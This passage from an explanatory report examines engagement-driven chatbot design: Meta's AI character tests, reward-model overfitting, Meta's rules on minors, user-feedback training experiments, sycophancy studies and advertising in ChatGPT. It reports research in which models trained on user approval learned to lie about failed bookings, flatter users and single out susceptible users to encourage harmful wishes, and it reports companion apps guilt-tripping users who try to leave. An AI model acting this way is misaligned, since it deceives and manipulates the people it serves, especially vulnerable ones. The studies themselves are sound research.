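| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention, so maximising length would have been a mistake even for a company that cared only about keeping customers. The reported changes are relative. If 10 of every 100 new users would have come back on day 30 anyway, 13 would have come back with the model that did best on retention. Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, not users' well-being.

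### Eight tests on users

The table below shows Meta's results after launch. The last two columns give the reward model's approval, meaning how often it preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's. One covers conversations with ordinary users, and the other covers internal conversations, which staff and contractors held with the characters.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Approval, users' conversations | Approval, internal conversations |
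|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight deployed versions improved both depth and breadth, but their detailed figures show that only six did. Seven versions raised depth, but one of them, version 8, lowered breadth. In four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), both gains were larger than the margin of error.

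Even so, the eight changes together would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74% if each test compared a version with the one before and every gain lasted. The seven-day tests were too short to show whether the gains lasted, and Nie and colleagues say that model updates do not account for all of the growth they saw. Some gains also came from new features. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which was about the whole gain of version 9. Version 10 let characters send pictures unasked.

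### Version 12

The reward model scored Version 12's replies higher in 70.7% of users' conversations, the highest figure of any version. But with real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%, just outside the margin of error.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, the form of Goodhart's law described earlier in which training finds answers that the reward model overrates. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from, and version 12's replies had moved too far from them. One warning sign was that the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time in the internal conversations.

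The team then decided to keep approval below 65%, ideally at 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and brought the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also passed 65%, before the rule existed, and was one of the most successful. So only one of the three versions above the limit, version 12, failed. The gap between the two approval figures fits the results better, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 or less for every other version. Nie and colleagues also treat a wide gap as a warning sign, but a single failure is weak evidence for either rule.

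Both rules protect engagement. Meta discovered the error because users sent fewer messages. If the same overfitting had produced replies that flattered people into longer chats, depth would have risen and version 12 would have passed the test.

### More cheerful and less preachy

The characters' tone changed as the versions went on. A language model graded samples of their replies:

- Replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8.
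- Replies with a "preachy", or moralising, tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6.
- On a separate measure, replies free of preaching rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11.

The published figures for tone stop at or before version 11, so they do not cover versions 13 and 14, which brought two of the three largest gains in depth. They also do not show that training for engagement caused the changes, since the team was trying to reduce needless refusals and lecturing too.

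Many users will have welcomed the change, because being lectured about a harmless joke is tiresome. Characters also got better at staying in role, and the share of replies that broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But some remarks that sound preachy are useful. If a user tells a character that she has stopped eating, urging her to see a doctor may be the best reply, and a falling rate of preachy replies does not show whether characters still give such advice. Nie and colleagues also did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful reply can disagree with the user or flatter them.

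A chatbot can also develop a habit that is not rewarded. In one experiment, engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If emotional tone spreads in the same way, correcting the reward model would not be enough to stop a character from becoming steadily more intimate.

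Version 7 lost some general ability, solving 50.5% of problems on a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. This loss matters more to users who ask a character for facts than to those who use it for role-play.

### Effects the report does not measure

Nie and colleagues describe the characters as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but the only effects on users they measure are forms of engagement. They did not survey users about loneliness, mood or whether the time was well spent, though Facebook had asked such questions about its feed years earlier. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside Meta, combined questions about well-being with chat records from users of Character.AI, a rival service.

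An average also doesn't show which users account for a gain. Suppose 100 people use the characters in a week, and 90 send 20 messages each while 10 send 300 each. Depth is 4,800 ÷ 100 = 48. A gain of 19.4%, the best in Meta's tests, adds 931 messages. Everybody might send about nine more, or the 10 heaviest users might each go from 300 to 393 while nobody else changes. The first result suggests a slightly better product, while the second would be a reason to find out how those 10 people are doing. The report gives no breakdown that would show which of the two happened.

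It also gives no breakdown by age and does not mention minors.

### Safety checks and the rules behind them

Meta handles safety mostly through checks outside the training objective. Software checks characters when users create or change them, and rejects any that fail a required rule. People review doubtful cases. During chats, software blocks messages and replies that break the company's standards. Before release, a new model must pass automated tests and withstand testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Training also included examples of safe replies. Nie and colleagues report that needless refusals fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 on a test set drawn from users' conversations. They do not publish the rate of unsafe replies that got through.

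Publishing such a rate would be practical. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) relays WIRED's finding that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

A filter is also only as strict as the rules it enforces. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set standards for its assistant and its characters. Under these standards it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The standards did not allow the bots to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved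 the rules, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said it conflicted with the company's broader policies, and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The document shows what the rules permitted, but not how often characters talked to children this way. Even so, it weakens the assurance that every reply complied with Meta's standards, because a reply could comply and still be objectionable to almost any parent.

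Other reports suggest that managers wanted the characters to be less restrained. *Engineered for Attachment* (2025), a post on the academic Punya Mishra's blog, summarises a press investigation that relied on internal sources. According to these sources, Meta loosened its limits after Zuckerberg complained that its characters were "too boring" compared with rivals, and staff had objected to testing romantic role-play on young people. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025) notes that Reuters also reported an instruction from Zuckerberg to make the chatbots as engaging as possible. These are second-hand accounts of private conversations. If they are right, the company's leaders, the training reward and the launch metric all favoured engagement, and the safety rules were the main restraint.

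Adults can be vulnerable too. *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025) also recounts Horwitz's story of a man with a cognitive impairment who died while trying to travel to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was a real person.

### Regulators and the pause for teenagers

Concern about minors predated 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that when Meta introduced characters based on celebrities in 2023, it promised a feature to alert parents the first time a teenager talked to one. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about chatbots that year. He wrote again after the Reuters report, arguing that Meta had revised its rules only after they became public.

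In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, to provide information about companion chatbots. The orders are not an accusation, because the FTC (2025) issued them under its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Holyoak wrote that she had asked for the study after reports that employees might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users.

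Meta first set its chatbots to avoid sensitive subjects with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would stop teenagers from using the characters until a new version was ready. The pause covers anyone who gave a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta's software identifies as a likely teenager, according to The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. Meta presented the pause as a step towards a better product with parental controls. But it also had legal and competitive reasons to act, because the Los Angeles trial over Instagram was due to start a week later and Character.AI had already announced a similar ban.

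Teenagers kept access to the Meta AI assistant. In October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the assistant's own app, according to Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026). Parents can see the subjects a teenager has raised in the past seven days, which may include mental health, but they cannot read the teenager's messages or the chatbot's answers.

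## Experiments on chatbots that seek user approval

Meta's engineers kept users' ratings out of the main reward for their AI characters because the ratings were noisy. Outside researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot learns from users' approval. Others have randomly assigned people to an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one and compared the effects on them.

### Training on thumbs-up

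Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. After each round of conversations, training made the well-rated kinds of answer more likely, and the new version then talked to simulated users in the next round.

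| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | Having taken the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
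| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds and grew stronger, although the original model had behaved well in almost every setting.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy-style conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such answers. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they revealed about themselves, encouraged their harmful wishes, and gave everyone else sound advice.

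An example with invented numbers shows why training on user approval leads a chatbot to encourage harmful plans only when the user is susceptible. Suppose 1,000 people describe a harmful plan and 20 of them are susceptible. Of those 20, 90% would give a thumbs-up to encouragement and 20% to sound advice. Of the other 980, 10% would give a thumbs-up to encouragement and 90% to sound advice.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from 980 others | Approval from 20 susceptible users | Total |
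|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone soundly | 882 | 4 | 886 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 882 | 18 | 900 |

Targeting brings the most approval, but only 1.6% more than giving everyone sound advice. In an A/B test, it would look to a company like a slightly better product.

The experiment relies on assumptions about how people rate answers, so it shows what training does if some users reward harmful encouragement, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly because exposing people to such a chatbot would raise ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used real evaluators and found that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also found the same habits in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest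 more than three times the size of the Llama model. All these models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT today, so the result is evidence about a training method rather than about how any current product behaves.

### Remedies and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harm only a little. They also had an OpenAI model remove conversations it judged harmful before each training round. Filtering helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer customers away from booking, which is harder to detect.

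Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem. A chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores of models that still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, but a test built from typical messages could miss behaviour that only unusual users trigger.

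*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a broader test that extends results published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. People in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model, and some of their decisions had real stakes. The researchers separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or actions, because a model that uses such tactics more often may not have more effect. But a test with 1,000 typical participants would include only about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of users, too few to estimate the effect on that group well.

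### When training increases agreement

Training on approval doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training with a reward model described earlier.) When a user states a false belief, the chatbot may agree or correct it. In an idealised version of the training,

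odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (M for agreeing answers ÷ M for corrections)

M is the average of e^(k × reward) over each group of answers. k, the inverse of β in the earlier cereal cafe example, measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Sycophancy grows when the ratio is above 1.

A few overrated answers can dominate M because it is an average of exponentials. Suppose a chatbot agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. The reward model gives every correction 1 point. It gives 0 points to nine in ten agreeing answers but mistakenly gives 3 points to the rest, so agreeing answers average only 0.3 points.

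| Strength of training, k | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 58% |

With the same reward model, light training makes the chatbot more honest and heavy training makes it flatter users. An engineer who checked only the average rewards would expect honesty to improve at every strength of training.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

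Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, because people tend to reward replies that repeat their own misconceptions. If they are right, ChatGPT's users would be more likely to reward flattery with their thumbs ratings than Meta's annotators, who rated replies to strangers.

They proposed subtracting points from answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In the example, a penalty of 0.86 points at k = 2 would return the share of agreeing answers to 20%. They proved that their version changes the model as little as possible, but left testing its practical benefit to others. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy. Any such penalty needs software that can detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, which is feasible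 for trivia but much harder for a quarrel between partners.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, compared the judgements of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with those of people. The study's 2025 preprint also lists GPT-5 and dates the tests to March–August 2025. The comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and where the community had decided that they had. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In an example Cheng gave the radio station KIOS (*AI's a suck up*, 2026), a chatbot excused someone who had left rubbish in a park because there were no bins.

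The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, counting only answers that took a clear side. A typical model took a clear side in about 1,430 of 6,560 answers, so explicit endorsements made up roughly one answer in ten. Many other answers may have approved by implication, and Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted in other ways.

Press reports, including ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, repeated the finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do. The figure appears to be an average difference in percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time on ordinary advice questions, compared with 39% for people.

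### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either justified or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences between participants who got approving replies and those who got critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

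| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends | Stated likelihood of using the AI or adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

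A friendlier tone did not change the advice's effect on participants' judgement of the conflict. Participants rated advice less highly when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them as much. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The effects were large for such short exchanges, but the design makes them hard to interpret. Researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment compares flattery with condemnation. Criticism may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the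 live chats. A person who was in the right and became less willing to apologise may have received good advice.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that agreed with users on one group and a neutral chatbot on another. The neutral chatbot presented several views, and a second step removed validating phrases. In a study of conflicts with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than the neutral one did. This suggests that part of the gap in the Science study came from the criticism, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

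### Three weeks of agreement

In their longest test, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose topics on which thoughtless approval could do harm. All three chatbots ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

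At the end of the experiment, users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. This difference of 0.20 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Users of the agreeable chatbot also felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the result as a comparison effect, in which friends seem less satisfying when compared with a chatbot that offers immediate understanding.

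Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the inclination to ask the AI for advice differed between groups, by 0.19 SD. The groups did not differ detectably in humility, in how well other people seemed to understand them, or in how they compared themselves with the average person. The agreeable chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, or change their mood compared with the other chatbots. The fall in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, though the researchers had planned to measure it. The effects that did appear were no stronger among people with weaker friendships, so in this trial the harm was not confined to an isolated minority.

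### Loneliness and dependence

The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also tested whether the way people use a chatbot makes them lonelier or more dependent on it. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), the 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that each participant earned $100 and that the team registered its questions in advance.

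Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users, so limiting a chatbot to practical subjects may not prevent it. Heavy use was correlated with worse outcomes in every group, but this does not show that it caused them.

Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been lonelier without it. The trial could also easily have missed an effect the size of those found in experiments on social media feeds, where changes to the ranking rarely shifted well-being by even 0.05 SD. Without adjusting for starting scores, a trial with about 327 people in each of three groups has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.22 SD or more.

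Studies of companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company, conflict. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less in-person contact and, through it, lower well-being. Earlier well-being was a far stronger predictor, and how long people had used chatbots made no detectable difference. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Factors that did help explain loneliness included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use. Neither study assigned people to use a companion, so either result could reflect who chooses to use one.

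The case that agreeable chatbots benefit users is strongest for the moment of use. In the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the others, and found the conversations more helpful. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite surveys in which many young people found it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor. A flattering chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, but comparing one chatbot with another doesn't test that. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no gain in mood over the three weeks, however, and another trial they cite found that people readily followed AI advice without becoming better off.

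A chatbot can also help people by disagreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI led to a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### Leaving a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. Researchers had a GPT model play a user who chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies implied that the user was leaving too soon. Others suggested that the companion would suffer if the user left, pressed the user to answer a question, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

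In the two-selves model, a user who says goodbye has decided to stop, so a reply that keeps them for another ten messages adds nothing they wanted. That reply would still count as a success under a measure of conversation length or under Meta's prediction of whether a user will continue within ten minutes. But such replies alone do not show that a company trained its chatbot to keep users from leaving. Language models learn from human writing, in which people in love often beg each other to stay, and a character designed to be clingy will do the same.

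### Whether people prefer the worse adviser

Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told KIOS that sycophantic chatbots, like social media, use personalised feedback loops to drive engagement. The comparison depends on whether people return to a chatbot that serves them badly.

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk with unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, for only three exchanges each, and pick one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of participants, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who picked it said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4% preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot.

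People who like flattery may not recognise it. In the *Science* study, participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Yet people can spot flattery if asked to look for it. In tests for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than restrained ones. A label or warning might therefore help some users, but Cheng and colleagues doubt that changing the style alone would, because a neutral tone did not weaken the effect.

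These preferences make chatbots harder to correct than feeds. Twitter users who rated individual posts liked the political posts chosen by the ranking less than those in a chronological feed, so the company could learn from a survey that engagement was misleading. Participants in the Science study, however, rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. Satisfaction surveys would therefore favor flattery much as return visits do. Ibrahim and colleagues found harm only when they asked about life outside the chat.

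The Science study found a 13% rise in stated willingness to return, but its participants had used the chatbot once, for pay, and stated intentions are weaker evidence than behavior. In the three-week trial, the dropout rate was not significantly higher for the challenging chatbot, though a $10 bonus for finishing gave participants a reason to stay. OpenAI's A/B test of the withdrawn GPT-4o version and Chai's 30-day tests measured actual return visits, but not whether users were better or worse off. To settle the question, a company would have to randomly assign users a more or less agreeable model for several months, count who comes back, and ask both groups about their friendships and decisions.

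## Advertising in ChatGPT and rival business models

A chatbot maker that sells advertising has another reason to want people to come back. Sam Altman told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that he hated ads and that advertising was a "last resort" for OpenAI (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). The company then burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Even so, in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI announced its advertising plans the next month and began testing ads on 9 February 2026.

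### The February test

The first advertisements went to logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. More expensive plans had none. OpenAI asked the first advertisers to spend at least $200,000, according to an Adweek report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026). A labelled advertisement appeared below the answer, and the user could dismiss it or ask why it was there. Free users could turn advertising off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

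OpenAI chose advertisements by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's response to earlier advertisements. This personalisation was on by default, as Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, pointed out. In OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company made three main promises:

- **Answers:** advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT writes.
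- **Data:** advertisers never see chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as views and clicks.
- **Sensitive topics:** no advertisements appear near subjects such as health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts to belong to someone under 18.

### How the system picks an advertisement

AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* explains the system for choosing advertisements that OpenAI's engineers described in October. A second language model, called the orchestrator, reads the conversation, summarises it and retrieves possible advertisements. It first judges whether any would be useful to the user, and only then considers their value to the advertiser. The model that writes the answers runs separately and cannot see the advertisement unless the user shares it.

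If several advertisers qualify, they compete in something close to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. An advertiser therefore gains little by bidding less than a customer is worth to it. The highest bidder can lose, because a common formula in online advertising multiplies the bid per click by the predicted chance of a click. If one shoe company bids $3 and has a 2% chance of a click, showing its advertisement is worth 6 cents on average. If a rival bids $2 and has a 4% chance, showing its advertisement is worth 8 cents, so the rival wins.

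In this example the more relevant advertisement also earns more, which supports OpenAI's argument that serving users and making money go together. But Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for advertising at OpenAI, told AdExchanger that users' preferences for brands show up in models that predict clicks and purchases. YouTube had found by 2012 that clicks are a poor proxy for usefulness.

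Keeping the two systems apart matters because language models are easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines a study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator gently nudged them towards it. OpenAI's design prevents advertisers from buying such a nudge, but managers could still use advertising revenue as a metric when choosing which version of the answering model to launch. OpenAI has promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue, but outsiders cannot observe these choices.

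### Growth and changes to the rules

OpenAI extended the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the spring, and to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. By 21 October advertising was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reportedly reached $100 million within six weeks of the launch. By the end of August it had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

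The rules changed as the business grew. The right-hand column draws mainly on a late-October version of OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Subject | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults on Free and Go | Logged-out users as well |
| Position | Below the answer | Also on screen while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Order of competing advertisements | Most relevant first | Relevance and advertisers' bids |
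| Excluded health topics | "Health" | "Personal health" |
| Measurement for advertisers | Totals such as views and clicks | Also tools that link advertisements to purchases |
| Influence on answers | None | None |
| Optimising for time spent | No | No |

OpenAI had announced one of these changes in February, when a spokesperson said that the next round would include logged-out users, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. The change weakens the protection for minors, because OpenAI predicts age from an account's history and a teenager who has not logged in has no account to assess. But OpenAI shows logged-out users only advertisements suitable for all ages.

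The promise about sensitive topics has narrowed. Ritendra Datta, an engineering lead, told AdExchanger that the software distinguishes people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, from people learning about mental illness, who may see them. Under OpenAI's advertising policies, a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out advertisements. The distinction is reasonable for a student writing an essay on depression, but people often ask about an illness in general terms because they fear they have it.

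OpenAI also cited WeightWatchers as a company that won customers more cheaply in early trials, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Many of WeightWatchers' likely customers will be talking about their weight. The software has to classify a request for low-calorie recipes as being about either cooking or personal health.

Outside tests have not shown a clear breach. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, put 50,006 commercial prompts to ChatGPT and found advertisements on about 26% of them. About one in seven of the advertisements were unrelated to the prompt, as were more than half of those in the "Relationships" and "News & Politics" categories, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. The prompts in "News & Politics" may not have been political, because SE Ranking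 chose the categories and a question about newspaper subscriptions, for example, could fall under news.

OpenAI appears to have kept the letter of its promise not to give chats to advertisers, since nobody has shown that it does. But advertisers can now send OpenAI records of purchases. Evertune, a marketing company, also lists location targeting and "custom audiences", which usually start from an advertiser's own list of customers, among the new advertising tools. Netpeak's *ChatGPT Ads доступен в Украине* (2026) reports that results became cheaper when advertisers supplied more detail about each sale, such as an email address to match with a user. In February OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting, and these tools make it more important to know how strict those guardrails are.

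The best evidence on whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers comes from an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación and colleagues, which Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarises. They ran more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements, all clearly separated from the answers. This confirms that the advertisements were labelled, but proving that advertising doesn't influence answers would require comparing the same answers with and without an advertising business behind them.

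The audit also found that accounts simulating people from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that rate held over a gap of $50,000, the richer account's odds would be about 36% of the poorer one's. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was advertisers' targeting, the simulated conversations or something else.

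In March OpenAI reported that advertising in ChatGPT had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Few dismissals could also mean that people ignore them. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, which Gizmodo cites, 83% of respondents said they would keep using free ChatGPT with advertising. If most people stay regardless, usage figures will be a poor measure of whether they trust it less.

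### Hitzig's argument

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. In a New York Times essay published two days later, she wrote that she did not consider advertising immoral and that it could pay for access for people who cannot afford subscriptions. But she worried about combining advertising with "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive.

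Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles but doubted that later ones would, because the business would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent. It had promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. In her account, this happened gradually, under pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement.

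She also thought that OpenAI's existing pursuit of daily users had probably encouraged flattery. The evidence for that is mixed, as the history of GPT-4o shows, but her main argument rests on a separate question, whether a company will keep a promise once breaking it becomes profitable. Most of the changes since February have gone in the direction she predicted, giving advertisers more places to advertise, more data or more influence over what users see. They don't yet confirm her prediction, because OpenAI has kept its most important promises and some of the changes have ordinary explanations.

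Hitzig rejected the choice between advertising and restricting the best models to people who can pay, and offered three alternatives:

- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI for work employees once did would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for others. American telecoms companies similarly pay into a fund that keeps phone and internet service affordable in rural areas and for people on low incomes.
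- **Binding oversight.** A board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversational data advertisers' targeting may draw on. Her partial precedents were German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, and Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content moderation bind the company.
- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. In MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, members store their health records and decide case by case whether researchers may use them.

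A cross-subsidy would remove the incentive to advertise. A 5% surcharge on $20 billion of business revenue would raise $1 billion, as much as ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue in August. But if only one company charged it, customers could move to a rival. The telecoms fund avoids this because every carrier has to contribute. Oversight would leave the incentive in place but limit how the company could act on it, so it would work only if the board could inspect the advertising system. A data trust would require users to set general rules in advance, because an advertising system draws on chats within seconds. MIDATA does not have this difficulty, since a researcher can wait for permission to use a health record.

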